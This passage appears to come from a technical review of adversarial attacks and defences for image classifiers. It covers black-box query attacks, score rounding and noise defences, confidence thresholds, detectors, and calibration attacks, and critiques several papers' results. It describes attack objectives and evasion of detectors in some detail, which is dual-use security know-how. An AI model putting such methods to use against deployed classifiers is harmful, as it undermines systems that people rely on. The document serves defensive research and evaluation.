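Duwe and colleagues ran each attack for 30,000 queries on 200 pictures per network and added up the perturbation over the whole run. Dividing their totals by the number of queries gives a rough average perturbation of 4.9 for DACES on seven ImageNet networks and 6.2 for HopSkipJump, the next best. DACES had the lowest total on the four ResNets but not on the two VGG networks or the vision transformer, where CGBA, an attack that follows the curvature of the boundary, had less than half the total of DACES. On CIFAR-100, DACES came third of five on average, so the claim that it performs best on average over both datasets holds only if they are pooled.

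DACES has a clearer advantage in speed. It took 25 seconds per ImageNet picture, compared with 75 for CGBA, the next fastest of the attacks that ran on graphics processors. It also finds small perturbations on pictures where the other attacks do poorly. When the smallest perturbation from any of the five attacks was used for each picture, the average L2 norm was 1.44, and it rose to 2.26 without DACES.

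### What a "certifiable" attack guarantees

The voting idea has a more rigorous version. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, search for a whole distribution of adversarial images instead of a single one. They look for a centre x′ for which random noise ξ satisfies

P[label(x′ + ξ) ≠ y] ≥ p

where y is the correct class and p is the success rate that the attacker wants to guarantee. The attack queries a batch of noisy copies, by default 50, counts the wrong labels, and calculates a statistical lower bound on the true share. It can then generate as many new images from the distribution as it likes, each with at least probability p of being misclassified, without testing them on the target first.

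The "provable confidence" in the title is statistical confidence in the attack's success rate, not the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. An image distribution could have a guaranteed success rate of 90% even if the classifier gave each wrong answer with only 20% confidence. The default guarantee is also modest, a success rate of at least p = 10%. At a statistical confidence level of 95%, 10 wrong labels out of 50 are enough to certify it, and even 50 out of 50 would certify a success rate of only 94%.

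To reduce the perturbation, the attack moves the centre towards the original. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, it can move the centre by any vector of length up to

σ · (Φ⁻¹(q) − Φ⁻¹(p))

without new queries, where q is the lower bound at the current centre. With σ = 0.25 and q = 94%, it can move 0.71 units if p is 10%, but only 0.07 if p is 90%. A higher guaranteed success rate therefore requires a larger perturbation, much as a higher confidence threshold does. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, raising p from 50% to 95% doubled the distance from the original to the centre, from 9.9 to 20.0. The total perturbation rose only from 85.9 to 88.4, because the noise itself accounted for most of it.

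Those images are very noisy. At the default σ of 0.025, one version of the attack reduced a ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet from 67.9% to 1.4% with 148 queries and an L2 perturbation of 13.7. That is several times the perturbation that HopSkipJump reaches after 30,000 queries, though the noise also helps the attack avoid detection. Blacklight, a defence that looks for suspiciously similar queries, detected none of these attacks but nearly all of the 24 conventional ones that Hong and colleagues tried.

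### Rounding the scores

A service can keep returning scores but round them. With two decimal places, a target class with a probability of one in a million shows as 0.00 until its probability reaches 0.5%. In the earlier ImageNet example, where the target class's log-odds rise from −13.8 to −1.7 before it takes first place, the attacker would get no direct feedback from that class's score for about 70% of that rise. Averaging the rounded scores of many noisy copies of the image could recover part of the signal, but would take more queries.

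Once the target class leads, rounding scores to two decimals hardly hinders the attacker, who can still see whether confidence has reached 95%, to within half a percentage point. It hardly affects honest users either, since no score changes by more than that. Coarser rounding would obstruct the attacker for longer but would also make the scores less useful. Returning only the label is the extreme case.

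### Adding noise

Noise makes each comparison between candidates less reliable. An operator can add it to the input, the logits or the network's internal features, or multiply all the logits by a random factor.

Adding noise to the logits can weaken label-only attacks more than attacks that use the scores. Hong and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the logits of their ImageNet classifier. The average success rate of label-only attacks fell from 60% to 24%, while that of score-based attacks fell only from 72% to 62%. Label-only attacks work where the top two logits are nearly tied, so a little noise often flips the label. The certifiable attack already counts labels over many noisy copies, and its average success rate stayed at 99%.

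This noise also flips the labels of some ordinary images and changes the scores of all of them. Multiplying the logits by a random positive factor keeps every label the same but does more damage to calibration. One published version draws the factor uniformly between 0.5 and 10. With two classes, a prediction with 73% confidence can then be reported with anything from 62% to 99.995%, and the reported score exceeds 95% about three times in four. If the operator applied a 95% rejection threshold to these altered scores, an attacker could pass it with an image that the underlying model classifies with only 73% confidence. Rejection should therefore use the original score, even if users receive the altered one.

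### Scores that point the wrong way

An attacker can average out random noise, so some defences distort the scores systematically. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA) reverses the slope of the returned logits over short stretches while keeping their overall level about right. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, designed a defence that chooses the misleading direction more deliberately.

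Let f be the highest probability minus the second highest, which an untargeted attacker wants to reduce, and f̃ the same difference in the scores that the service returns. The defence looks for altered scores that minimise the inner product of the two gradients,

⟨∇f(x), ∇f̃(x)⟩

so that an attacker who follows the returned scores moves in a poor direction. It limits the total change to the probabilities to 0.5 and always preserves the top label. To find the direction, it needs the gradients of all the logits, which the operator can compute but the attacker can't. On ImageNet it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores, to save time.

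Javeri and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on a ResNet-18 classifier using 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, with at most 1,000 queries per picture. SignAttack estimates only the signs of the gradient, and BruSLeAttack changes a few pixels.

| Defence | Loss of accuracy | Square Attack (L2) | Square Attack (L∞) | SignAttack (L∞) | BruSLeAttack (L0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.8% | 99.4% | 99.0% | 79.8% |
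| Noise on the input | 1% | 24.9% | 80.5% | 66.5% | 82.9% |
| Noise on the logits | 0.6% | 21.0% | 64.1% | 38.8% | 68.6% |
| Random logit scaling | 0% | 12.8% | 47.3% | 21.1% | 51.8% |
| AAA | 0.1% | 9.8% | 43.4% | 32.1% | 66.8% |
| Gradient confusion | 0% | 4.2% | 30.7% | 14.5% | 38.6% |

Gradient confusion is clearly the best defence in this table, but on a vision transformer, AAA did better against the L∞ Square Attack, the L2 Square Attack and SignAttack. The L∞ Square Attack succeeded in 26.7% of cases against AAA, compared with 33.8% against gradient confusion. The paper is therefore wrong to say that gradient confusion gives lower attack success rates in every configuration.

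The explanation for the good results is also incomplete. Javeri and colleagues prove that the probability of an attacker misjudging whether a very small random step helps is θ/π, where θ is the angle between the true and the apparent gradient. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the average angle was 25 to 28 degrees, so the attacker would misjudge about 15% of steps. But a direction that is 27 degrees off still gives 89% of the progress per small step, and losing the other 11% would hardly stop an attack. Yet when the L∞ Square Attack succeeded against the defence, it took only 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without the defence. The attack apparently succeeded almost at once or not at all, so something besides the average angle seems to have blocked the later search.

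Their other theorem, on attacks that estimate gradients, is weaker evidence. It shows that the defence raises an upper bound on how far the attacker remains from a solution, but a higher bound doesn't prove that the attack is slower.

### What honest users lose

Preserving the top label protects accuracy, but the altered probabilities can still mislead people who rely on them. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, gradient confusion changed the returned probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, more than AAA (0.28), logit noise (0.26) or random scaling (0.33). Some changes reached 1.25, so the final adjustments evidently exceed the nominal limit of 0.5. Because the probabilities still add up to one, at most half of the total change can fall on any one class. The average change could therefore shift the stated confidence by up to 29 percentage points, for example from 95% to 66%.

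Javeri and colleagues don't report calibration error, so it is unclear how much of the change affects the top class. Even the least altered picture had a total change of 0.07, so ordinary users would always receive distorted scores. The defence also makes each prediction take about 15% longer.

### Attackers who know about the defence

An attacker who knows that the scores are unreliable can adapt. Javeri and colleagues tested two such attacks on the vision transformer. One averages ten answers for each image to remove random noise, and the other, called Pendulum, can reverse direction when progress stalls. The more successful attack reached 40.5% against AAA, 36.2% against random scaling and 30.1% against gradient confusion.

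The last figure understates the worst case, because the ordinary L∞ Square Attack had already succeeded 33.8% of the time against gradient confusion on the same network. Both of the supposedly better-informed attacks therefore seem to have done worse. Averaging couldn't have helped them, because this defence is deterministic and returns the same scores every time it is given the same image. If 33.8% is the worst case, gradient confusion is still better than random scaling, but only slightly.

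A more obvious response is to ignore the scores. Gradient confusion never changes the predicted label, so it has no effect on a label-only attack. Javeri and colleagues did not test one. HopSkipJump or DACES would need many more queries than a score-based attack on an undefended model, and the image would lie at the decision boundary, where the wrong class has only a slight lead. If the system acts only on predictions whose original score is high, the attacker must move the image further past the boundary without knowing when to stop. Altering the scores may therefore be a better defence against attackers who need a confident error than against those who need only a wrong label.

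## What a confidence threshold adds as an attack goal

If a system declines to act on uncertain predictions, a wrong label with low confidence does no direct harm. The attacker needs a wrong answer with confidence above the rejection threshold, so a robustness test for such a system should count only those errors. The system's rejection threshold is therefore a natural value for the attacker's confidence threshold τ. This argument assumes that the test actually searched for confident errors and that rejections do little harm.

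### Counting the errors that a system would accept

This set-up is usually called selective classification. As *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes it, a second function scores each prediction, and the system abstains if the score is below a threshold. The traditional score is the softmax confidence. Performance is measured by coverage (the share of inputs the system answers) and accuracy on those inputs.

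Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 pictures for each of two classifiers, with these invented results:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 900 | 600 |
| Wrong label with at least 95% confidence | 300 | 500 |

The attack's top-1 success rate is 90% on A and 60% on B, so B is safer by that measure. But if the system rejects predictions with less than 95% confidence, A is safer, because only 30% of attacks on A succeed, compared with 50% on B.

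The 30% is a poor measure of how many images can pass the threshold if the search stopped at the first wrong label, because some of the other 600 might have passed after a few more queries.

*One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (2020) used single-pixel changes to attack a classifier that looks for mitosis (cell division) in tissue images. When the goal was to make normal tissue look like mitosis, the score rose above 0.5 in 173 of 205 attempts (84%), but never above 0.95. Hiding mitosis was easier, with the score falling below 0.5 in 91% of 3,749 attempts and below 0.05 in 24%. Setting τ = 0.95 would therefore rule out every success at faking mitosis and about three-quarters of the successes at hiding it. An attacker who could change more than one pixel would presumably do better.

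### Why adversarial training makes confident errors rarer

A simple bound suggests that a threshold should work especially well on adversarially trained networks. Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, started from the quantity that such training minimises. For each image, take the largest cross-entropy loss that any allowed perturbation can cause, and call the average over all images L. If some perturbation gives a wrong class a probability of at least p, the true class has at most 1 − p, so the loss on that image is at least −ln(1 − p). Since the average is only L, the share of such images can be at most

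L / (−ln(1 − p))

With an illustrative value of L = 0.5, the network can assign a wrong class at least 50% probability on at most 72% of images, at least 95% on at most 17%, and at least 99.9% on at most 7%. A network under attack can therefore make many low-confidence errors but few high-confidence ones.

The bound covers only perturbations within the training budget, and it is useless if L is large. On CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues found that confidence separated correct from incorrect predictions well for small perturbations. It stopped doing so as the L∞ budget approached 0.03, close to the 8/255 used in most robustness tests.

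### Training a network to be unsure

Ordinary adversarial training asks for a confident, correct answer on every altered image within the budget. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suspected that this is why it protects so poorly against larger perturbations and other norms. A network can't sensibly extend high confidence to regions it has never seen, but it can extend uncertainty. They therefore trained the network to become less confident as the perturbation grows. For an adversarial image with perturbation δ, the target probabilities are

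λ · (all on the correct class) + (1 − λ) · (equal for every class), with λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞/ε))^ρ

Training uses ρ = 10, so the target confidence in the correct class falls steeply as the perturbation grows. With ten classes, the target is 91% when the perturbation is 1% of the budget, 41% at 10%, and barely more than 10% from half the budget on. Half of each training batch consists of clean images with their normal labels, so the network still learns to classify.

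Stutz and colleagues also change the attack used inside the training loop. In ordinary adversarial training, the attack searches for the perturbation that most lowers the true class's probability. Theirs searches for the one that gives any single wrong class the highest probability. The Pareto attacks showed that lowering the true class's probability does not necessarily produce a confident error.

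Stutz and colleagues then set the rejection threshold to keep 99% of the clean images that the network classifies correctly. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, this gives a threshold of about 0.6. They use no adversarial images to choose it, so nobody can tune it to a particular attack.

### Thresholded robust error

The standard measure, robust error, is the share of test images for which some allowed perturbation gives a wrong label. Stutz and colleagues extended it to systems that reject:

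RErr(τ) = (images that some allowed perturbation gets mislabelled with confidence ≥ τ) / (images for which some allowed perturbation gets any label with confidence ≥ τ)

Suppose the attacker can get some version of 950 out of 1,000 images past the threshold, and can get a misclassified version past it for 380 of them. The thresholded robust error is 380/950, or 40%. At τ = 0 every image passes, so this equals the standard robust error. The threshold must keep 99% of the correctly classified clean images, because otherwise a defender could get a low error by rejecting nearly everything.

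Finding the worst perturbation for each image takes an extensive search. For each norm, Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with up to 50 restarts and up to 5,000 steps. Some used gradients, and others were black-box attacks, including the Square Attack and the method of Ilyas and colleagues, which they changed to maximise the probability of the leading wrong class. For each image, they kept the most confident error from any run.

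On SVHN, the new defence's network had a thresholded robust error of 23.6% under the best single attack run and 39.1% under all runs combined. For an adversarially trained network, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Testing with only one attack would have made the new defence look far better than it was. The main results pool white-box and black-box attacks, so they don't show how often a black-box attacker alone would get past the threshold.

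The table lists thresholded robust errors, in per cent, for ordinary adversarial training (AT) and the confidence-calibrated version (CCAT). The attack in the first row was the only one used to train either network.

| Attack | MNIST, AT | MNIST, CCAT | SVHN, AT | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, AT | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, training budget | 1.7 | 7.4 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
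| L∞, larger budget | 100 | 11.9 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| L2 | 81.5 | 0.3 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| L0 | 23.9 | 14.8 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |
| No attack | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.5 | 6.7 |

CCAT's advantage is mostly against attacks that neither network trained on. Against the L∞ attack at the training budget, it was better only on SVHN. On CIFAR-10, CCAT had an error of 68.4% against that attack, compared with 43.5% for a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that rewards consistent predictions on clean and altered images. The TRADES network had about ten times as many weights, though. On clean CIFAR-10 images, CCAT made fewer than half as many errors as AT.

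A confidence threshold gave almost no protection to networks without adversarial training. Their thresholded error at the L∞ training budget was at least 99.9% on all three datasets. An attack that aims for high confidence can achieve it on such networks, so rejecting low-confidence inputs can't replace adversarial training.

Stutz and colleagues also started attacks from random noise instead of a photograph, much as Nguyen and colleagues had done with evolutionary algorithms. On CIFAR-10, 83.3% of these images exceeded the confidence threshold of the normally trained network, 75.0% exceeded that of the adversarially trained one, and none exceeded CCAT's.

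### When rejection is itself a harm

These figures leave out any harm caused by rejecting an altered image. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving system that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a person to step in. An attacker who only wants to disrupt such a system can do so by lowering its confidence in the right answer, without causing a confident error.

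Chen and colleagues make the penalty for a rejection depend on the size of the perturbation. Rejecting a nearly unchanged image should count as much as an error, while rejecting a heavily altered one may be the best possible response. One version counts a rejection as an error if the perturbation is at most a fraction α of the budget ε, and gives no penalty beyond that. Another gives a penalty of (1 − r/ε)^t for rejecting a perturbation of size r, so with t = 2 a rejection at half the budget counts as a quarter of an error. For each image, the attacker gets whichever result is worse for the system. Since nobody knows the right α for every application, they recommend plotting robustness against α. At α = 0 only rejections of clean images count as errors, and at α = 1 every rejection does, which gives the standard robust error.

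CCAT does very badly by this measure. On MNIST, its loss was 0.168 when rejecting altered images never counted as an error. The loss rose to 0.926 when rejecting images changed by up to 5% of the budget counted as an error, and to 1.000 when that limit was 10%. For 99.3% of the test images, some change no larger than 0.02 led to a rejection. This follows directly from the training target, which sets confidence at only 55% for a perturbation of 0.02 when the budget is 0.3.

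Chen and colleagues instead propose rejecting an input if their system finds a tiny change that would flip its predicted label. On CIFAR-10, the change can be at most 0.0055 per value, or 1.4 brightness levels out of 255. In effect, the system rejects images near the decision boundary, whatever their confidence.

Suppose every clean image lies at least 0.75ε from the boundary, and the system rejects anything within 0.25ε of it. A perturbation of up to 0.5ε leaves the image outside the rejection zone, so the system still labels it correctly. A perturbation of size ε can move the image at most 0.25ε past the boundary, where the system rejects it. Without the rejection option, a perturbation of size ε could make the same classifier mislabel any image closer than ε to the boundary.

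The table gives losses on CIFAR-10, where 1 is the worst possible. All systems reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images.

| Defence | 8/255, rejecting altered images is free | 8/255, rejecting changes up to 5% of the budget is an error | 16/255, rejecting altered images is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT with a confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.895 |
| TRADES with a confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.849 |
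| CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.912 |
| TRADES with the boundary check | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.781 |

The boundary check beats a confidence threshold on the same kind of network in every column, though its loss of 0.781 at the larger budget is still poor. On MNIST, it does worse than a threshold under the cost formula with t = 2 because it rejects many heavily perturbed images that other networks classify correctly.

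CCAT also had a higher error on MNIST in the new tests (16.8%) than in its own paper at the same budget (7.4%). Chen and colleagues attribute such gaps to their stronger attacks. They also count the rejection of a clean image as an error, but CCAT rejected only 1.8% of clean MNIST images, so this can explain only a small part of the gap. On SVHN the error rose from 39.1% to 54.7%, though the rejection threshold and the budget had also changed. The original evaluation evidently missed many confident errors, even though it used seven attacks with many restarts.

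### How detectors fared against confident images

A confidence threshold is a simple detector. Other detectors check for different signs of tampering, and their results often depend on how confidently the model classifies the adversarial images.

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses autoencoders trained only on clean images. An autoencoder is a network that reproduces its input from a simplified internal version. MagNet rejects an image if an autoencoder reproduces it badly. Otherwise, it passes the image through an autoencoder to remove small perturbations and then classifies the result. On MNIST, MagNet rejected or correctly classified more than 99% of Carlini–Wagner adversarial images at every tested logit margin κ from 0 to 40.

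On CIFAR-10, the defense's success rate stayed above 80% as the confidence margin κ rose from 0 to 100, but it dipped in the middle of the range. The autoencoder can remove the small perturbations at low κ, and the detector can flag the large ones at high κ, but neither works fully in between. A higher margin therefore doesn't always help an attacker who faces a detector, because it requires a larger perturbation.

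However, the attacker in these tests knew nothing about MagNet. Meng and Chen report that MagNet's performance fell sharply when the attacker knew its parameters, and they hoped to prevent this by picking one of several autoencoders at random. Within months, in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) made images that took the defence into account without access to the defender's own autoencoders. They succeeded in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 perturbation rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10, which is small in absolute terms. They used a margin of only κ = 1, so high confidence contributed little to their success. The sweep from 0 to 40 had tested only an attack that ignored the detector, so it gave almost no evidence about attacks that took the detector into account.

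A detector can fail even against an attack that was not designed to evade it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, compared three detectors that examine a network's internal features. LID estimates the number of dimensions in which the features vary around an image, the Mahalanobis detector measures how far they lie from the average of each class, and KD+BU combines their density with an estimate of the network's uncertainty. On one CIFAR-10 network, with thresholds that rejected 5% of clean images, LID caught 98% of ordinary Carlini–Wagner images and the Mahalanobis detector caught 95%, but KD+BU caught only 9%.

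When Yang and colleagues mixed images of different confidence levels, all three detectors did poorly. They suggest that the signs these detectors rely on may exist only near the decision boundary, where attacks that minimise perturbation leave their images. Results from Stutz and colleagues are consistent with this. When they attacked only the classifier, partly by maximising confidence in a wrong class, the robust errors on CIFAR-10 were 99.0% with LID and 94.1% with the Mahalanobis detector.

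Yang and colleagues' own method masks one pixel at a time and records how much the predicted class's probability falls. The drop varies more from pixel to pixel for adversarial images near the boundary than for clean images. This difference also disappeared at high confidence, so they extended the method to the network's middle layers, where a misclassified image has not yet moved fully into the wrong class. They report that the extended version detects adversarial images of mixed confidence. But all six attacks in their main comparison target the classifier and not the detector, and MagNet had passed the same kind of test.

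### Detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives a general reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. Its theorem covers any classifier that can reject inputs, including one with a confidence threshold. Such a classifier is robust at distance ε if it classifies the clean image correctly and never accepts a wrong label within ε. Tramèr proves that one can use it to build a classifier that never rejects inputs and is robust at distance ε/2.

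The new classifier runs the original system on the altered image and uses the system's label if it gives one. If the system rejects the image, the new classifier searches all inputs within ε/2 of the image for one that the system accepts, and uses the system's label for that input.

This works because the altered image is at most ε/2 from the clean one, so the clean image is inside the search area and the search always finds an image the system accepts. Any other image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the clean image. The system is robust at that distance, so any image it accepts there gets the correct label. The search would take far too long in practice, but Tramèr argues that this hardly weakens the result, because nobody knows how to use extra computing time at prediction to gain robustness.

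The theorem offers a quick way to check whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, but the best known classifier reached 30%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them would have implied a breakthrough in classification, which none of their papers mentioned. He says the main reason for these claims is that most of the detectors were tested only against fixed attacks that took no account of the detector.

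CCAT's result against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 passes this test. An error of 52.2% at a budget of 2 implies that a slow classifier exists with roughly 48% accuracy at a budget of 1. That is about as expected, since the best classifiers in Tramèr's comparison reached 66% accuracy at a budget of 0.85 and 36% at 1.35.

A converse theorem shows that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. Allowing a defence to reject inputs can therefore roughly double the perturbation it withstands. Results with mathematical guarantees closely match this. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

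### What benchmarks measured in 2026

Standard benchmarks still mainly report robust accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under attack. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) warn in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* that this measure can hide confident errors. They compare models trained with seven methods, letting each model reject inputs whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and vary that threshold over its whole range. They measure uncertainty by entropy, which is low when one class has nearly all the probability.

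One study tested CIFAR-10 networks against AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. It measured the share of images each system could accept while keeping the error rate among them to 5%. For three strong existing methods, the shares were 26%, 23% and 18%. The first of these networks correctly classified about 52% of the attacked images, so it had to reject at least half of its correct answers to meet the 5% limit.

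Their broader finding is that higher robust accuracy does not reliably bring better rejection. The main score is the share of all images that are both misclassified and accepted, averaged over every level of coverage, so lower is better. With basic data augmentation, TRADES classified more attacked images correctly than plain adversarial training (52.9% against 51.6%) but had a worse score on them (12.8 against 12.3). The results for IKL-AT, a recent method, are weaker evidence. Averaged over clean and attacked images, it had better accuracy than plain adversarial training (69.9% against 68.1%) but a worse score (8.00 against 7.85). On attacked images alone, its score was better (11.8 against 12.5), so the worse average came from the clean images.

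Sournac and colleagues go too far when they conclude that uncertainty no longer separates right from wrong predictions under attack. Plain adversarial training gets 48.4% of the images wrong. At that error rate, a perfect ranking would score 11.7 and a random one 24.2, so a score of 12.3 is close to perfect.

The ranking probably looks this good because AutoAttack is designed only to make the label wrong. Many of its errors may lie just past the decision boundary, where uncertainty is high and they are easy to reject. An attack also designed to produce low entropy would probably worsen the scores and further reduce the coverage of 18% to 26%. Sournac and colleagues' new method had the best average accuracy (71.8%) and the best average score (6.5), but it has not been tested against such an attack.

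### Arguments for and against τ as a goal

Setting the threshold τ by a clean rejection rate is much less arbitrary than picking a value such as 75%, 95% or 99.9%, because an operator can say how many correct predictions the system can tolerate losing. The rate is still a choice, but it mattered little in the experiments by Stutz and colleagues, where keeping 98% or 95% of the correctly classified clean images, instead of 99%, improved robustness only slightly.

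Setting the threshold by the clean rejection rate also helps correct for differences in calibration. The same τ can be much harder to reach on one classifier than on another, as the temperature example showed. If the threshold is set to reject a fixed share of clean images, doubling the temperature in that example lowers the threshold from 95% to 81% along with the images' confidence, so exactly the same images pass. This correction is exact only for two classes. With more classes, changing the temperature can change which of two images has the higher confidence, so some differences between classifiers remain.

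Dropping τ and measuring the smallest perturbation that changes the label, as some prefer, can be seriously misleading for a system with a confidence threshold. At the full budget, CCAT trains the network to give every class the same probability rather than to preserve the label. A smallest-perturbation attack would probably find wrong labels easily and make the network look weak, although the system would reject many of them. Measuring the smallest perturbation is better for a system that acts on every prediction, and it needs no threshold. It also suits the boundary check of Chen and colleagues, which ignores confidence.

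A high τ can also be stricter than an attacker needs. If the system never rejects anything, top-1 success is enough, and if its threshold is 60%, as on SVHN, an attack that reaches 70% has already succeeded. That attack would be a failure in the Luxembourg experiments, where τ is 99.9%. When an evaluator doesn't know the system's threshold, it is best to report success at every τ, as Stutz and colleagues do when they plot robust error against the threshold.

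Such a curve can come from a single attack run. With a fixed perturbation budget, a search that keeps raising the wrong class's probability until its queries run out gives a final confidence for each image. The share of images above each τ can then be calculated from those confidences. This would slightly understate what an attacker who knows the threshold could do. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), which describes an evaluation tool, points out that such an attacker gains by putting the remaining effort into images that have not yet passed.

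## Changing the confidence while the predicted label stays the same

If a system acts on confidence scores, an attacker can do damage without changing any predicted labels. Lowering the confidence of a correct prediction below the rejection threshold makes the system discard it or send it to a person, while the system will accept a wrong prediction if the attacker raises its confidence above the threshold. Obadinma, Zhu and Guo studied such attacks in detail in *Calibration Attacks* (2024), and they credit Galil and El-Yaniv with identifying the threat in 2021.

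### Two objectives and a fixed label

Let k be the class that the model predicts for the original picture, and pₖ(x′) the probability of that class for the altered picture x′. An underconfidence attack minimises the lead over the runner-up,

pₖ(x′) − maxⱼ≠ₖ pⱼ(x′)

and an overconfidence attack minimises 1 − pₖ(x′). In both, class k has to stay in first place and the perturbation has to stay within the budget ε.

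The requirement that the label stay the same restricts only the underconfidence attack. Raising the probability of the predicted class k can't change the label, but lowering it moves the image towards the decision boundary, and a step that crosses the boundary changes the label.

A third version, maximum miscalibration, combines the two by lowering confidence on pictures the model gets right and raising it on pictures the model gets wrong. The attacker has to know the right label for each picture, which for photographs they can usually tell by looking.

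Obadinma and colleagues adapted the Square Attack's random search for black-box access. Their version keeps a new square only if the objective falls and the predicted label stays the same. They left out the striped starting pattern, which often changes the label by itself. The search stops after 1,000 steps, or earlier if the objective drops below 0.01, which means the lead is under 1 percentage point or the confidence is over 99%. The main experiments use an L∞ budget of 0.05.

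### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence (15 in these experiments) and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions. In one bin, 80 predictions have an average confidence of 95%, and 72 of them (90%) are right. The other 20 are in a second bin and have an average confidence of 60%, and 14 of them (70%) are right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06.

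This classifier gets 86 of 100 pictures right. An underconfidence attack that brings the confidence of every prediction to 50% raises the ECE to 0.36. If an overconfidence attack brings every confidence to 100%, the ECE is 0.14, which is the error rate. Maximum miscalibration puts the 86 right answers at 50% and the 14 wrong ones at 100%, which gives an ECE of 0.86 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 1 = 0.57.

There is an upper limit. With K classes, the top class always has a probability of at least 1/K, so a right answer can add at most 1 − 1/K to the error and a wrong answer at most 1. For a classifier with accuracy q, the largest possible ECE is therefore

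q(1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) = 1 − q/K

With ten classes, the limit in the example is 0.914.

### Results on two kinds of network

Obadinma and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT) on 500 test pictures from each of three datasets. CIFAR-100 has small photographs in 100 classes, Caltech-101 has pictures of objects in 101 classes, and GTSRB has pictures of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The last four columns give the ECE before and after each attack.

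| Network and data | Accuracy | Before | Underconfidence | Overconfidence | Maximum miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.540 | 0.124 | 0.606 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 96.6% | 0.035 | 0.361 | 0.028 | 0.397 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | 97.2% | 0.019 | 0.396 | 0.029 | 0.419 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 93.5% | 0.064 | 0.572 | 0.043 | 0.616 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 96.1% | 0.137 | 0.426 | 0.081 | 0.415 |
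| ViT, GTSRB | 94.7% | 0.040 | 0.459 | 0.029 | 0.519 |

The underconfidence attack needed few queries, from an average of 74 for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 to 334 on Caltech-101. Average confidence fell from 91.6% to 46.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 93.6% to 60.5% on Caltech-101.

On CIFAR-100, maximum miscalibration reached an ECE of 0.606 on ResNet-50, far below the theoretical limit of 0.991. The objective is a likelier cause of this gap than the limited number of steps, which is how the paper explains such gaps. The objective reaches its minimum as soon as the top two classes tie, even if each still has nearly 50% confidence. If every correct prediction had 50% confidence and every wrong one had 100%, the ECE would be only 0.56. Running the search for 5,000 steps instead of 500 also made little difference.

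A gradient-based white-box version did worse on this network, with an ECE of 0.187. But it took only ten steps and discarded a random 95% of each underconfidence update to avoid changing the label, so this result is weak evidence about what gradient-based attacks could achieve.

### Confident errors without a new label

The overconfidence attack looks harmless in the table because the ECE fell in four of the six rows and rose by only 0.01 in a fifth. Before the attack, for instance, the ViT on CIFAR-100 was right 93.5% of the time but had an average confidence of only 88.2%, so raising its confidence improved its calibration.

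The ECE obscures the harm from overconfident errors because it averages over all predictions, and high confidence is appropriate for most predictions of an accurate network. ResNet-50 gets 11.9% of CIFAR-100 pictures wrong, and its average confidence after the attack was 99.6%. At most 4% of the pictures can then have less than 90% confidence, so at least 7.9% of all pictures are misclassified with 90% confidence or more, although the attack changed none of their predicted labels. Success rates computed only on pictures that were correctly classified before the attack leave out these errors, while the thresholded robust error of Stutz and colleagues includes them.

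Starting with a picture that the model already mislabels can be an easy way to get a confident error. If the model gives the wrong label 60% confidence and there is only one other plausible label, the wrong label's log-odds must rise by 2.5 to reach 95%. If the model instead gives the correct label 95% confidence, the wrong label's log-odds must rise by 5.9. However, the attacker must first find a mislabeled picture and can't choose which wrong label it has.

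### Steering towards a chosen value

The fourth attack draws a random target confidence between 1/K and 1 for each picture, then raises or lowers the model's confidence towards it. The resulting scores should look plausible but carry no information.

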